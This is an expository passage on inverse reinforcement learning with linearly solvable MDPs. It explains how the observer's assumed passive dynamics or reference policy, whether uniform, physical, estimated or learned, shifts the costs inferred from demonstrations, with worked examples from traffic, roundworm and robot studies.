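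Transport researchers tend to see the equal split as the problem. They use the recursive logit model, in which a driver chooses one road at a time. In its standard form it gives the maximum entropy path probabilities, and *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) connects it to inverse reinforcement learning. In an example from *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (Knies, Lorca and Melo, 2020), two of the three routes share a stretch that accounts for 1.9 of each one's total cost of 2. Those two are nearly the same route, so a probability of a half for the separate route is more sensible than a third.

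Their remedy is to subtract κ log k from the value of each junction with k exits, where κ measures how much drivers dislike large sets of options. With κ = 0 this is the maximum entropy model, and with κ = 1 it has the same form as an LMDP with a uniform random walk. Fitting κ to data can therefore place drivers between the two models. Knies and colleagues fitted the model to 1,832 car trips recorded by GPS in Borlänge, Sweden, and estimated κ at 0.20, with a standard error of 0.04. When they added a measure of each link's expected traffic, which also corrects for overlap, the estimate rose to 0.62.

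Both estimates are many standard errors from 0 and from 1, so neither model describes these drivers. An observer should correct the difference between 8 exits and 2 by 0.28 nats if κ = 0.20, or by 0.87 if κ = 0.62, instead of the full 1.39. The large change between the estimates is a reason for caution. Junctions with more roads may also take longer to cross, and the estimates of κ could partly reflect that delay, since the basic model included only travel time and a constant for each link.

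The two models also value bad options differently. A maximum entropy demonstrator gains from any extra option, like the person with passing tastes, but a bad option leaves an LMDP demonstrator worse off. Adding an exit with a cost-to-go of 5 to a junction with two exits at 1 each lowers the junction's cost-to-go by 0.01 nats in the maximum entropy model and raises it from 1 to 1.40 in the LMDP.

### What counts as one option

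Uniform passive dynamics depend on how the observer describes the states. Suppose a walker in a hallway can step back, stay or step forward, each with passive probability one third. On a grid of one-metre cells with one step per second, walking 10 metres without a pause has a control cost of 10 log 3 = 11.0 nats. With half-metre cells and half-second steps, the same walk at the same speed has a control cost of 20 log 3 = 22.0 nats. The finer grid halves the variance of the passive walk over each second, and in the continuous-time formula the control cost of a push is inversely proportional to that variance. The maximum entropy model has a similar problem, since the number of possible ten-second paths rises from 59,049 to about 3.5 billion on the finer grid.

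Duplicated options distort the inferred rewards even without a grid. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and otherwise takes whichever bus comes first, red or blue. An observer who lists the options as "car" and "bus" infers that they are equally good. An observer who lists the two colours separately sees probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, and infers that each bus is 0.69 nats worse than the car. If the blue bus stops running, this second observer predicts that the commuter will drive 67 per cent of the time, even though the commuter does not care what colour the bus is.

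The observer could avoid the error by giving each colour of bus a passive probability of one quarter and the car one half, though the passive dynamics would then no longer be uniform over the three options. An LMDP with uniform passive dynamics at each step gives these probabilities if the decision is described in two stages (car or bus, then red or blue). The two-stage description does not help in the maximum entropy model, because there are still three paths. If the observer instead merges a bus and a train into "public transport", their combined passive probability falls from two thirds to one half, and the observer can no longer tell which one the commuter prefers.

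The observer's list may also include options that the person does not have. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) shows that a robot learning from human demonstrations may infer the wrong objective if it misjudges which movements the person can make.

### Experiments with similar options

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested how people respond to near-duplicate options. They showed online participants a picture of a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to choose a route. With one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent chose the left. Another 37 people saw the same picture with two more good routes on the right. If people treated each route as a separate option, 23 per cent should have chosen the left. If they treated the three on the right as one, the figure should have stayed at 47.5 per cent. In fact, 41 per cent chose the left.

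This differs significantly from 23 per cent but not from 47.5 per cent. With only 37 people, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the extra routes may have had a moderate effect. The participants also chose between drawings and did not have to walk anywhere.

Bobu and colleagues proposed LESS, a model that divides the weight of each path by the number of similar paths, counting closer ones more heavily. In LMDP terms, this gives a path with many similar alternatives a lower passive probability. They showed that the standard model learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many alternatives and too much from one that resembles few. LESS requires the observer to decide which features make two paths similar.

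Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and inferred each person's preferences using random samples of alternative paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results across samples than the standard model did, but only with samples of 100 paths or fewer. The advantage disappeared with 300 or more, and the standard model was more consistent when the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations. They could not check which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

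The same concern arises when developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding near-copies of an answer can change the rewards that the standard method learns. The mechanism is different, because the method ranks answers by their average win rate against the others in the dataset, and adding copies changes that comparison set. The remedy is similar to LESS and gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats this kind of stability as a formal requirement for reward learning.

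### A person without inertia or habits

Uniform passive dynamics are implausible as a model of a human demonstrator. They imply that, costs aside, someone halfway up a staircase is as likely to go up as down, someone walking briskly is as likely to turn round as to continue, and a commuter of ten years has no usual route. The inferred costs then have to account for gravity, momentum and habit. If a person with no destination goes straight on at crossroads 70 per cent of the time and takes each of the other three directions 10 per cent of the time, an observer who assumes uniform passive dynamics infers that whatever lies straight ahead is log 7 = 1.95 nats better than what lies in any other direction.

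Dvijotham and Todorov considered uniform passive dynamics especially unsuitable for physical systems, whose passive motion is often useful for control. They cited two-legged robots that walk efficiently by relying on their passive motion.

Some models deliberately put part of the missing structure into the costs. Ziebart and colleagues used road segments as states and gave turns their own features, so their model could represent a driver's reluctance to turn. This improves predictions, but the observer still cannot tell whether turning is unpleasant or merely unusual. The corrections for overlapping routes do not account for habit either. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) separates the correlation between routes that share roads from the correlation between repeated trips by the same traveller, and a model can account for one without the other.

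### The case for uniformity

With uniform passive dynamics, the observer needs only a list of possible next states. The observer doesn't have to record how the person behaves without a goal, which may be impossible, or fit extra parameters. The control cost in a state can never exceed log k(x), so no transition on the list gets a prohibitively high control cost because someone guessed a tiny probability for it. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the reward that the method selects as the most non-committal one consistent with the behaviour. This supports uniformity when the observer has no information about the person, but only relative to a particular list of states and features.

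The method also predicts behaviour well. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested their model on 7,403 trips. On average, its most likely route matched 78.8 per cent of the driver's route by distance, compared with 77.3 per cent for the action-by-action model and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. To save computation, they considered only reasonably good routes, which also removed many of the near-duplicates and detours that would have counted as options. The test trips were on the same road network as the training trips, so the number of exits could have caused an error in the costs that the test didn't reveal.

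In Dvijotham and Todorov's grid-world test, the inferred cost-to-go was very similar to the true one. The maximum entropy method gave the same result but took about 20 times as long. Uniform passive dynamics were a natural assumption in this test because the simulated demonstrator had no momentum or habits, and its cost did not depend on which neighbouring square it chose to enter.

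## Ways of choosing or estimating passive dynamics

Uniform passive dynamics require only a list of possible next states. For any other choice, the observer needs evidence about what would happen without control. Some of this evidence can come from physics, recordings, known action costs or the demonstrator's own behaviour. Todorov remarked that passive dynamics are a common notion in continuous problems, where they are usually a diffusion process. The notion is rare in discrete problems, where the usual choice is a random walk.

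### Switching off the control

The observer can find a mechanical system's passive dynamics by writing down its equations of motion and setting the control to zero. For example, when an upside-down pendulum with a weight on a one-metre rod is at an angle θ from upright, gravity changes its angular velocity by 9.8 sin θ radians per second squared. If random forces of amplitude σ also act on the pendulum, its angular velocity after a short time step h has a normal passive distribution, with a mean determined by gravity and friction and a variance of hσ². Dvijotham and Todorov built their pendulum's passive dynamics this way, with σ = 1 and h = 0.1 seconds.

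Without friction, a pendulum at rest 30 degrees from upright gains 0.49 radians per second on average in one such step, with a standard deviation of 0.32. To hold it still, the demonstrator has to cancel this average gain, at a control cost of 0.49²/(2 × 0.1) = 1.20 nats. Holding it still exactly upright has no control cost. An observer who assumed uniform passive dynamics would calculate the same control cost at both angles and mistake the effort of resisting gravity for a difference in state cost.

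The equations of motion do not give the size of the noise, which the observer has to measure or assume. They also exist only for systems that somebody has already modelled. For other systems, a program can estimate them from experience. Kinjo, Uchibe and Doya did this to control a robot with an LMDP in *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* (2013). Their program recorded states and control signals, then used least squares to fit a model that predicts each change of state from both. Setting the control signal to zero in the fitted model gives the mean of the passive dynamics. Kinjo and colleagues set the noise amplitude σ by hand to adjust how much the robot explores.

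The first test of the method used a simulated pole that a motor has to swing upright, with 1,000 random samples. A linear model can't represent gravity correctly, because the pull varies with the sine of the angle. The controller based on it still got the pole upright, but at a higher total cost than one based on the true dynamics. Adding 25 bell-shaped functions of the state to the model brought the cost close to that of the true dynamics. Both models estimated the effect of the control signal almost exactly (0.997 and 1.011, where the true value was 1).

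The second test used a real wheeled robot that had to drive up to a battery pack, guided by its camera. One model was linear, and the other added products of the state and the control signal. The two predicted about equally well, but both poorly predicted where the battery would appear in the image after a turn. Every controller still brought the robot almost to its goal within 10 seconds. The more complicated model did slightly worse, perhaps because it fitted noise in the training data.

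These results are encouraging for control but less informative about inferring costs. A controller can correct for a bad prediction because it observes the state again at every step, but an observer inferring costs has no such correction. In the pendulum problem, the slope of the cost-to-go is the passive mean minus the observed mean, divided by hσ². With hσ² = 0.1, an error of 0.05 radians per second in the model's passive mean causes an error of 0.5 nats per radian per second in the slope, and more recordings of the demonstrator do not reduce this error.

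The observer can't choose σ freely either, because σ sets the scale of the control cost. In principle, the observer can estimate σ from the scatter that remains in the demonstrator's behaviour. The demonstrator cannot change the variance of the next state in a continuous problem, so this scatter is an estimate of hσ². For human movement, the estimate will be too high if Nagamori and colleagues are right about the source of the scatter.

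### Recordings without the control or without the goal

Least squares needs a record of the control signals. An observer rarely has one for a person moving an arm, because those signals are commands to the muscles, but can compute a car's acceleration from video. In *Actor-Critic for Linearly-Solvable Continuous MDP with Partially Known Dynamics*, Nishi, James and colleagues (2017) used this to obtain passive dynamics without modelling other drivers. Cameras filmed a freeway for 45 minutes around the evening rush hour and recorded 637 merges. Each merge involved the merging car and the cars ahead of and behind the gap, and the state consisted of the three cars' relative positions and speeds.

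Nishi and colleagues subtracted the known effect of the merging car's acceleration from each recorded next state. Suppose the merging car is 5 metres per second slower than the car ahead, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for one second, and is then 3.2 metres per second slower. Without the acceleration it would have been 5.2 slower, so the car ahead must have sped up by 0.2. The passive transition is therefore from a relative velocity of −5 to −5.2 metres per second. It includes the effects of the other drivers' actions and the noise.

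A controller trained on these transitions merged successfully in 93 per cent of the held-out cases. The other two cars replayed their recorded paths, so they could not respond to the controller. Nishi and colleagues chose the state cost themselves and did not infer anybody's preferences.

Inferring a driver's preferences from such transitions is difficult for two reasons. First, the subtraction removes the direct effect of the acceleration but not other drivers' reactions to it. If the car behind brakes because the merging car is pushing in, the braking becomes part of the passive dynamics, although the merging driver caused it and may have counted on it. Second, the model defines "no control" by convention as holding speed, whereas a car slows down when its driver does nothing.

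Sometimes the observer can remove the goal instead of the control, by recording the demonstrator when nothing is at stake. The estimate p̂(x'|x) is then the number of moves from x to x' divided by the number of moves from x. This estimate adds sampling error. For example, 27 Heads in 100 tosses give the log-odds of the coin with a standard error of 0.23. If the observer also estimates the passive coin's log-odds from 100 tosses without a stake, that estimate has a standard error of 0.20, and the inferred difference in cost has a standard error of 0.30.

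Rare moves are harder to estimate. Suppose a state has four possible next states and the observer never sees one of them in 100 passive moves. The raw estimate of that move's probability is zero, which would forbid the move. The usual fix is to add a small number to every count. Adding 1 gives the unseen move a control cost of 4.6 nats and adding ½ gives 5.3, but the observer has no evidence for either figure.

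People rarely move without a purpose. In *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP*, Kohjima, Matsubayashi and Sawada (2017) interpret the passive dynamics of a city as the movements of a person equally interested in every place, and point out that nobody can observe such a person. An observer might instead use the average movements of many people going to different places. If 60 per cent of drivers turn left at a junction and one particular driver turns left 80 per cent of the time, the inferred preference for the left is log 4 − log 1.5 = 0.98 nats. This is how much more that driver prefers the left than the average driver does, because the estimated passive dynamics, p̂, already include any goals that most drivers share.

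### A model of inertia

A compromise is to assume a simple form for the passive dynamics and estimate only a few numbers in it. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) did this for the roundworm *C. elegans* in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, which they believed was the first study to apply inverse reinforcement learning to a freely behaving animal. Worms raised at a constant temperature with plenty of food later move toward that temperature, while worms kept there without food move away from it. Yamaguchi and colleagues wanted to know what information guides these movements.

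They kept worms at 20°C, with or without food, and put 80 to 150 at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end than at the other. The plates ran from 14 to 20°C, from 17 to 23°C or from 20 to 26°C. A camera tracked the worms for an hour. A worm does not know its position on the plate, so the state consisted of the temperature T that the worm was experiencing and D, the rate at which T was changing.

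The passive dynamics assume that a worm without a goal keeps going in roughly the same direction. On an even gradient, a worm moving in a straight line at a steady speed has a constant D. After a time step Δt, the new values therefore follow two normal distributions:

T' has mean T + DΔt and width σ_T

D' has mean D and width σ_D

Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the mathematics did not require normal distributions and that any others would have been possible.

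They chose the two widths by cross-validation. They divided the recordings into nine equal parts, estimated the cost-to-go from eight of them using trial widths, and calculated the log-likelihood of the ninth part under that estimate. They repeated this with each part left out in turn and kept the widths with the highest average log-likelihood. They used the same procedure to set the strength of a smoothness penalty, which they had added to Dvijotham and Todorov's method so that similar states would have similar costs-to-go. In a test on artificial data, the penalty reduced the error by 88 per cent.

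For fed worms, the most desirable state was a steady 20°C. Warming up was more desirable in colder places, and cooling down was more desirable in warmer places. A second band of desirable states ran along D = 0 at all temperatures, which corresponds to the worms' known habit of following lines of equal temperature. Starved worms showed this second band too, but they avoided 20°C whether they were warming or cooling. A model that used both T and D predicted the fed worms' movements better than one that used only T (p = 0.0002).

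To check that the two bands had not arisen by chance, Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the whole inverse method to 1,000 surrogate data sets. They made each one by shuffling the recorded temperatures in a way that nearly preserved their autocorrelation, which is how strongly each reading resembles the ones shortly before it. Both bands were significantly stronger in the real data than in the surrogates (p < 0.001 for each). Since the surrogates contain the same temperatures as the real data, the test shows that the order in which the worms experienced those temperatures mattered. It does not test the inertia model, because they used the same model to analyse the surrogates.

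Comparisons between groups provide stronger evidence. When the researchers genetically removed the AFD neurons, which respond to changes in temperature, the dependence on D disappeared. Removing another type of temperature-sensing neuron changed the results little. The passive dynamics had the same form in every group, so an error in that form is unlikely to explain why only some groups lost the dependence.

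The widths are a weaker part of the method, because cross-validation finds the widths that best predict how the worms moved while pursuing their goals, and these may not be the widths of uncontrolled movement. Suppose a quantity has a passive variance of 1 and the demonstrator's cost-to-go is v(x') = ½(x' − m)², where m is the preferred value. Multiplying the passive density by exp(−v) gives a normal distribution with variance ½. At a state whose passive mean is m, an observer who assumes a passive variance of ½ and no preference predicts exactly the same behaviour. Data from other states can separate the two explanations, but only if the rest of the passive model is right. The widths also affect the size of the inferred costs, because doubling a width divides the corresponding slope of the cost-to-go by four.

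It is also doubtful that the model describes inertia. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that inertia prevents a moving worm from turning suddenly, but a worm about a millimetre long has almost no momentum and would stop if its muscles stopped working. Moving steadily in one direction is therefore a form of control. The model also fits only part of the worms' behaviour. The worms alternate between long runs and occasional sharp turns, and the inferred desirability was unrelated to how often they turned sharply. The researchers attribute this to having far more data points from runs.

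An experimenter could check the passive model by filming worms on a plate at a uniform temperature and calculating which temperatures they would have met on a gradient. That would give estimates of σ_T and σ_D from worms that had no gradient to follow.

### Solving for passive dynamics from action costs

When the demonstrator chooses among actions whose costs the observer knows, the observer can calculate p instead of estimating it. The stairs and the lift were a case in which each action had a certain outcome. With random outcomes, each action a that leads to next states with probabilities P(x'|x, a) has to satisfy

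q(x) + KL( P(·|x, a) || p(·|x) ) = l(x) + r(a)

Here r(a) is the known cost of the action and l(x) is the state cost in the original problem. In the forward problem l(x) is also known, but in their inverse version Dvijotham and Todorov assume that it is unknown and that the number of actions equals the number of possible next states. With k of each, there are k linear equations in k + 1 unknowns, which are the k values of log p and the difference l(x) − q(x). The requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 provides the remaining equation.

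Consider a machine that an owner can either leave alone or repair. Left alone, it gets worse with probability 0.9 and better with probability 0.1. A repair reverses these odds and costs 0.8 more. Let p be the passive probability that the machine gets worse. The two actions have the same probabilities in opposite order, so when we subtract one equation from the other, everything cancels except

(0.9 − 0.1) × log[p/(1 − p)] = 0.8

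The passive log-odds are therefore 1, so under the passive dynamics p the machine gets worse with probability 0.73 and better with probability 0.27. Leaving the machine alone has a control cost of 0.09 nats and repairing it has a control cost of 0.89 nats, which gives the required difference of 0.8. The state cost q is 0.09 below the original l.

Without any control, the machine gets worse 90 per cent of the time rather than 73 per cent. If the observer used 0.9 as the passive probability p, a repair would have a control cost of 0.8 × log 9 = 1.76 nats, more than twice its real cost. The two ways of choosing p agree only when a repair really costs 1.76 nats. An observer who sees the machine improve half the time would infer that the cost-to-go is higher in the worse condition by 1 nat if p is 0.73 and by 2.20 nats if p is 0.9.

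The less the owner's choice affects the machine, the more extreme the passive dynamics have to be. In this table, the repair always costs 0.8 more.

| Chance of getting worse if left alone / if repaired | Passive chance of getting worse | Control cost of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | no solution | |

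In the third and fourth rows, the passive probability lies outside the range that the two actions can produce. The machine would get worse 98 per cent of the time without control, but no choice the owner makes can raise this above 60 per cent. In the last row, two actions have identical outcomes but different costs, which no p can reproduce.

This method has worked well in tests. On Todorov's machine-repair problem, the approximate cost-to-go matched the exact one with an R² of 0.993. The policies were close to optimal on that problem and in Dvijotham and Todorov's grid worlds, but neither paper proves a bound on the error.

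The grid results are weaker evidence than they look. Every action there had the same cost, so the equations gave uniform passive dynamics, and the test never required a non-uniform p. The algorithm also had the exact frequencies with which the optimal policy visited each state. With a discount factor of 0.5, a cost five steps ahead counted for only about 3 per cent of an immediate one, which left less room for errors to build up along a path.

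Other researchers have extended the idea to problems in which a program has to learn as it goes. *Efficient Learning in Linearly Solvable MDP Models*, by Li and Schrater, shows how to construct passive dynamics from any transition matrix. Kinjo and colleagues cite a method by Mauricio Burdelis and Kazushi Ikeda for estimating passive dynamics from measured immediate costs when states and actions are discrete.

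The difficulty with human demonstrators is knowing their action costs. An observer may know a commuter's bus fare but not how much the commuter dislikes walking to the stop. The equations use costs in nats, so even to include the fare, the observer has to know how many nats a euro is worth to this commuter, which is the kind of thing inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to infer.

### Fitting passive dynamics and costs together

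Kohjima and colleagues took up the problem of learning p from the demonstrator's own transitions, which Dvijotham and Todorov had left to future work. They first proved that it cannot be solved without extra assumptions. Any observed behaviour can be fitted perfectly by setting every state cost to zero and taking the behaviour itself as the passive dynamics, so no amount of data can rule this explanation out. For the coin that lands Heads 27 per cent of the time, one extreme is a fair passive coin with a cost of 1 on Heads, and the other is a passive coin that already lands Heads 27 per cent of the time, with no cost. For every passive probability in between, some cost also fits, such as a cost of 0.5 for a passive probability of 0.38.

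To select one combination, Kohjima and colleagues define w(x'|x) = −log p(x'|x) and place normal priors centred on zero on the values of v and w. The algorithm also estimates the priors' standard deviations. The prior on v favours small differences in cost-to-go, and the prior on w favours passive dynamics close to uniform. If the standard deviations are equal, the coin's log-odds of 1 are split evenly between v and w, and the inferred cost of Heads is 0.5. If the prior on v has twice the standard deviation of the prior on w, the inferred cost is 0.8.

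They also assume that several demonstrators share the same passive dynamics and differ only in their costs. A tendency that varies from one demonstrator to another must then come from the costs. This helps with differences between people but not with what they have in common. Suppose that drivers at each of n junctions can go on to place A or place B, and that each of m groups of drivers favours A with log-odds of 1. The preference splits into a part V, due to the cost-to-go, and a part W, due to the passive dynamics, with V + W = 1. Each group has its own cost-to-go and each junction has its own passive dynamics, so with equally wide priors and plenty of data the best fit minimises

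m V² + n W²

The solution is V = n/(n + m). With three groups, the fit attributes a quarter of the preference to the cost-to-go if there is one junction, and three quarters if there are nine. The drivers behave the same way in both cases, and only the road layout differs. The full algorithm also adjusts the widths of the priors, so its answers would not follow this formula exactly.

Kohjima and colleagues applied the method to journeys by users of a smartphone navigation app in the Minato Mirai 21 district of Yokohama. They reduced the street network to a small graph and used five days from the spring holiday period of 2015 for training and another day for testing. They grouped the journeys by time of day rather than by person, into late morning, afternoon and early evening. Each group had its own cost function, but all three shared one set of passive dynamics, and the algorithm fitted the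 cost functions and passive dynamics together. The method predicted the test journeys better than Dvijotham and Todorov's method with uniform passive dynamics, and better than a version of itself that kept the passive dynamics at random starting values.

Better prediction shows that the fitted product of p and z is closer to the drivers' behaviour, but not that the division between p and z is right, because every division with the same product makes the same predictions. The inferred cost-to-go was lower near attractive locations, which is plausible, but the drivers' true costs are unknown. In a simulated grid world where the true values were known, the estimates approached them as the data increased. However, the true passive dynamics in that test were uniform, and the prior favours uniform dynamics.

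Sharing p also commits the observer to one view of what p means. Sharing makes sense if the passive dynamics describe the road network, which is the same for everybody. It makes less sense if they describe habit, because two commuters who live on the same street can have quite different habits.

*Learning An Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (2023) describes a related method in which the uncertainty is about the driver's internal model of the environment. It assumes that the driver acts on this model, which may be inaccurate, and estimates the model and the driver's preferences together from recordings of cars following other cars. Its structural assumption is a prior on how accurate the driver's model is. This prior has an advantage over one that favours uniformity, because the observer can measure how traffic behaves and has some reason to expect an experienced driver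 to know it.

### A learned policy as the reference

The observer can also use an entire behaviour model as the baseline. An early example is relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the path distribution closest in KL divergence to that of a baseline policy, rather than the one with the highest entropy.

Recent methods make the reference explicit at the level of single actions. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, the demonstrator incurs a KL cost, with weight ε, for departing from a reference policy μ. If Q(s, a) is the total future reward after action a in state s, with later control costs subtracted, the optimal policy satisfies

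log π(a|s) − log μ(a|s) = Q(s, a)/ε + a term that does not depend on a

Chen and colleagues train a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to imitate a demonstrator whose actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The model gives the slope of log π with respect to the action. Subtracting the slope of log μ leaves the slope of Q/ε, and later stages of the method turn Q into a reward.

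Suppose ε = 1 and a demonstrator's actions are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so their log-density has slope −4(a − 1). If the observer assumes a uniform reference, whose log-density has zero slope, the inferred Q is highest at a = 1. If the observer instead assumes a normal reference around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its log-density has slope −a. Subtracting this from the demonstrator's slope gives Q a slope of 4 − 3a, so Q is highest at a ≈ 1.33. An observer using the normal reference therefore concludes that the demonstrator would act more strongly than they usually do if there were no control cost.

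Chen and colleagues compared these two kinds of reference on three simulated walking and swimming tasks. Their normal reference came from a neural network that they initialised and froze, without fitting it to the demonstrations. The table gives the average return (total reward) with each reference.

| Task | Uniform reference | Normal reference | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 285 | 208 | 316 |
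| Walker | 4,933 | 4,722 | 5,861 |
| Hopper | 3,414 | 3,868 | 4,098 |

Neither reference was consistently better. The difference was large for the swimmer, but for the walker it was about the same as the variation between runs with the normal reference. The comparison shows that the choice of reference matters, but not which reference is true, because returns measure how well the resulting controller performs, not whether the reward is the demonstrator's own. Chen and colleagues say that demonstrations alone generally do not separate an unknown reference policy from the reward, and they leave estimating both to others.

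Fine-tuned language models are an unusual case in which the reference is known. Developers who fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning often penalise its KL divergence from the model they started with, and they still have that model. Suppose it gives two answers to a question probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and after training with a penalty weight of 0.1 the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the training reached its optimum, the reward for the first answer exceeds the reward for the second by

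0.1 × [ log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.2/0.8) ] = 0.18

An observer who assumed a uniform reference would get 0.04.

For people, an observer could train a similar model on the recorded behaviour of many others and use it as p̂. This is a population average that can take more of the situation into account. More information improves the model's predictions but does not necessarily make it a better reference. A model given only the junction a driver has reached predicts what the average driver would do there. If it is also given the driver's past journeys, it may predict that this driver will turn left 80 per cent of the time. If the driver does so, the log-odds cancel and the inferred preference is zero. The observer therefore has to decide which facts about the person to withhold from the model, and cannot use its predictive accuracy to make that choice.

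## How wrong passive dynamics distort the inferred cost

However an observer arrives at p̂, it will differ somewhat from p. Even a badly wrong p̂ can fit the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, because a large class of errors doesn't affect the fit. Errors in this class go entirely into the inferred costs, and an exact formula gives the resulting distortion.

### Errors that do not affect the fit

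Suppose that the observer misjudges the chance of entering each state by a factor h that depends only on the state entered:

p̂(x'|x) = p(x'|x) h(x') / c(x), where c(x) = Σ p(x'|x) h(x')

Dividing by c(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The demonstrator follows u* = pz/G, and the observer looks for a desirability ẑ that reproduces this behaviour when combined with p̂. The choice ẑ = z/h does so, because h cancels:

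p̂(x'|x) ẑ(x') = p(x'|x) z(x') / c(x)

Rescaling removes c(x), so every transition probability fits exactly. Taking logarithms gives v̂(x) = v(x) + log h(x). The sum of p̂ẑ over next states is G(x)/c(x), and the inverse formula for the state cost then gives

q̂(x) = q(x) + log h(x) − log c(x)

At a terminal state there is no next step, so the c term drops out.

If the observer overestimates how often people would drift into a state, the demonstrator seems to be avoiding that state, and log h makes the state look worse. The states that lead to it look better, because their own cost-to-go has not changed but the next state seems to have a higher one. The observer therefore has to assign them a lower state cost to keep the total the same.

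In the corridor with two rooms, both rooms cost 0.69 nats, and a person without a purpose moves toward the exit half the time. Suppose an observer believes that such a person would move toward the exit three times in four. Then h is 1 for room 1 and 3 for both room 2 and the exit, and c is 2 in both rooms. The formula gives

q̂(1) = log 2 + log 1 − log 2 = 0

q̂(2) = log 2 + log 3 − log 2 = 1.10

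The observer makes the same mistake about both rooms but underestimates the cost of one and overestimates the cost of the other.

The error in q̂(x) cannot exceed the range of log h over x and its possible next states, because c(x) is an average of h over those next states. Errors in the cost-to-go have no such limit and can build up over a long path. Suppose someone with no preferences wanders along a hallway of 100 steps with a door at each end, and steps east rather than west with odds of 1.1 to 1. An observer who assumes even odds gets the state cost of each position wrong by only 0.001 nats. But log h changes by 0.048 nats with every step, or 4.77 nats between the two doors, so the observer concludes that the person strongly prefers the east door. Starting from the middle of the hallway, the person reaches the east door 99 per cent of the time, but only because of the slight drift.

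The zero-cost explanation in Kohjima and colleagues' proof is the case h = z and c = G, for which q̂ = q + log z − log G = 0 in every non-terminal state.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of misspecification in maximum entropy models. Statistical misspecification means that the functions the observer fits are too simple to represent the behaviour. Behavioural misspecification means that the demonstrator does not follow the assumed decision model. The inferred reward is then still well defined, but it may not be the demonstrator's own. A wrong p̂ is a behavioural error, so more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong cost.

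### A commuter with a habit

Suppose a commuter at a junction takes route A 80 per cent of the time out of habit and route B otherwise. Route A costs 1 nat and route B costs nothing. The probability that the commuter takes A is

0.8 e⁻¹ / (0.8 e⁻¹ + 0.2) = 0.595

An observer who does not know about the habit assumes even odds. Then h(A) = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, h(B) = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and c = 1. The choices themselves reveal only the difference between the two costs, so to set their level we hold the cost-to-go at the junction at its true value. The observer infers

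q̂(A) = 1 + log 0.625 = 0.53

q̂(B) = 0 + log 2.5 = 0.92

The commuter is better off on B by 1 nat, but the observer concludes that A is better by 0.39 nats. The error is log 4 = 1.39 nats, which is the log-odds of the habit. The next table shows how the result changes with the strength of the habit when the true costs stay the same.

| Use of A by habit alone | Observed use of A | Inferred cost of A minus cost of B |
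|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 36% | 0.59 |
| 73% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 80% | 60% | −0.39 |
| 90% | 77% | −1.20 |

The inferred preference reverses once the habit's log-odds exceed the true difference in cost, so even a weak habit can make a weak preference appear reversed. An observer who sees only the middle column cannot tell which row applies.

Suppose a self-driving car without the habit, and so with even passive odds, takes over the commute. With the inferred costs, it takes A 59.5 per cent of the time, reproducing the commuter's behaviour, habit included. With the true costs, it would take A only 27 per cent of the time. In general, an agent that is given q̂ and whose own passive dynamics equal p̂ will copy the demonstrator exactly, because p̂ and q̂ together fit the demonstrator's behaviour exactly.

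Other agents do worse. One that has the same habit as the commuter and also uses q̂ takes A 85 per cent of the time, because the habit now counts twice. A navigation system that recommends the route with the lowest cost under q̂ always recommends A. If the commuter follows it, the average state cost rises from 0.595 nats per trip without help to 1 nat.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that imitating a demonstrator does not require knowing their true preferences. But many applications use the inferred costs in a new setting. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how researchers have inferred costs from expert demonstrations and used them to guide self-driving vehicles in environments new to the vehicles.

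### Why forecasts can still be right

With h and c of the form above, wrong passive dynamics do no harm to many forecasts. The reason is easiest to see over a whole path. Multiplying p̂ along a path gives its true passive probability, times h for every state the path enters, divided by c for every state it leaves. The factor exp(−q̂) contributes c/h for every non-terminal state and 1/h for the terminal one. Almost everything cancels:

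p̂(path) exp(−Σ q̂) = p(path) exp(−Σ q) / h(start)

The remaining factor is the same for every path from a given starting state, so it does not affect the path probabilities. If we add a known cost to any states, both sides change by the same factor. The observer therefore predicts the response to the new cost correctly, even with the wrong p̂ and q̂.

For example, suppose a city charges a toll worth 1 nat on route A. The commuter's use of A falls to 35 per cent, as the observer forecasts. The observer would also correctly calculate that a toll of 0.39 nats would divide the commuter's trips evenly between the routes.

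The observer would be wrong about whether the commuter benefits. Leaving aside the toll payments, the even split lowers the commuter's average state cost from 0.60 to 0.50 nats, but under the inferred costs, the average rises from 0.69 to 0.72 nats. Testing the forecasts would not expose the mistake, since they would all be correct.

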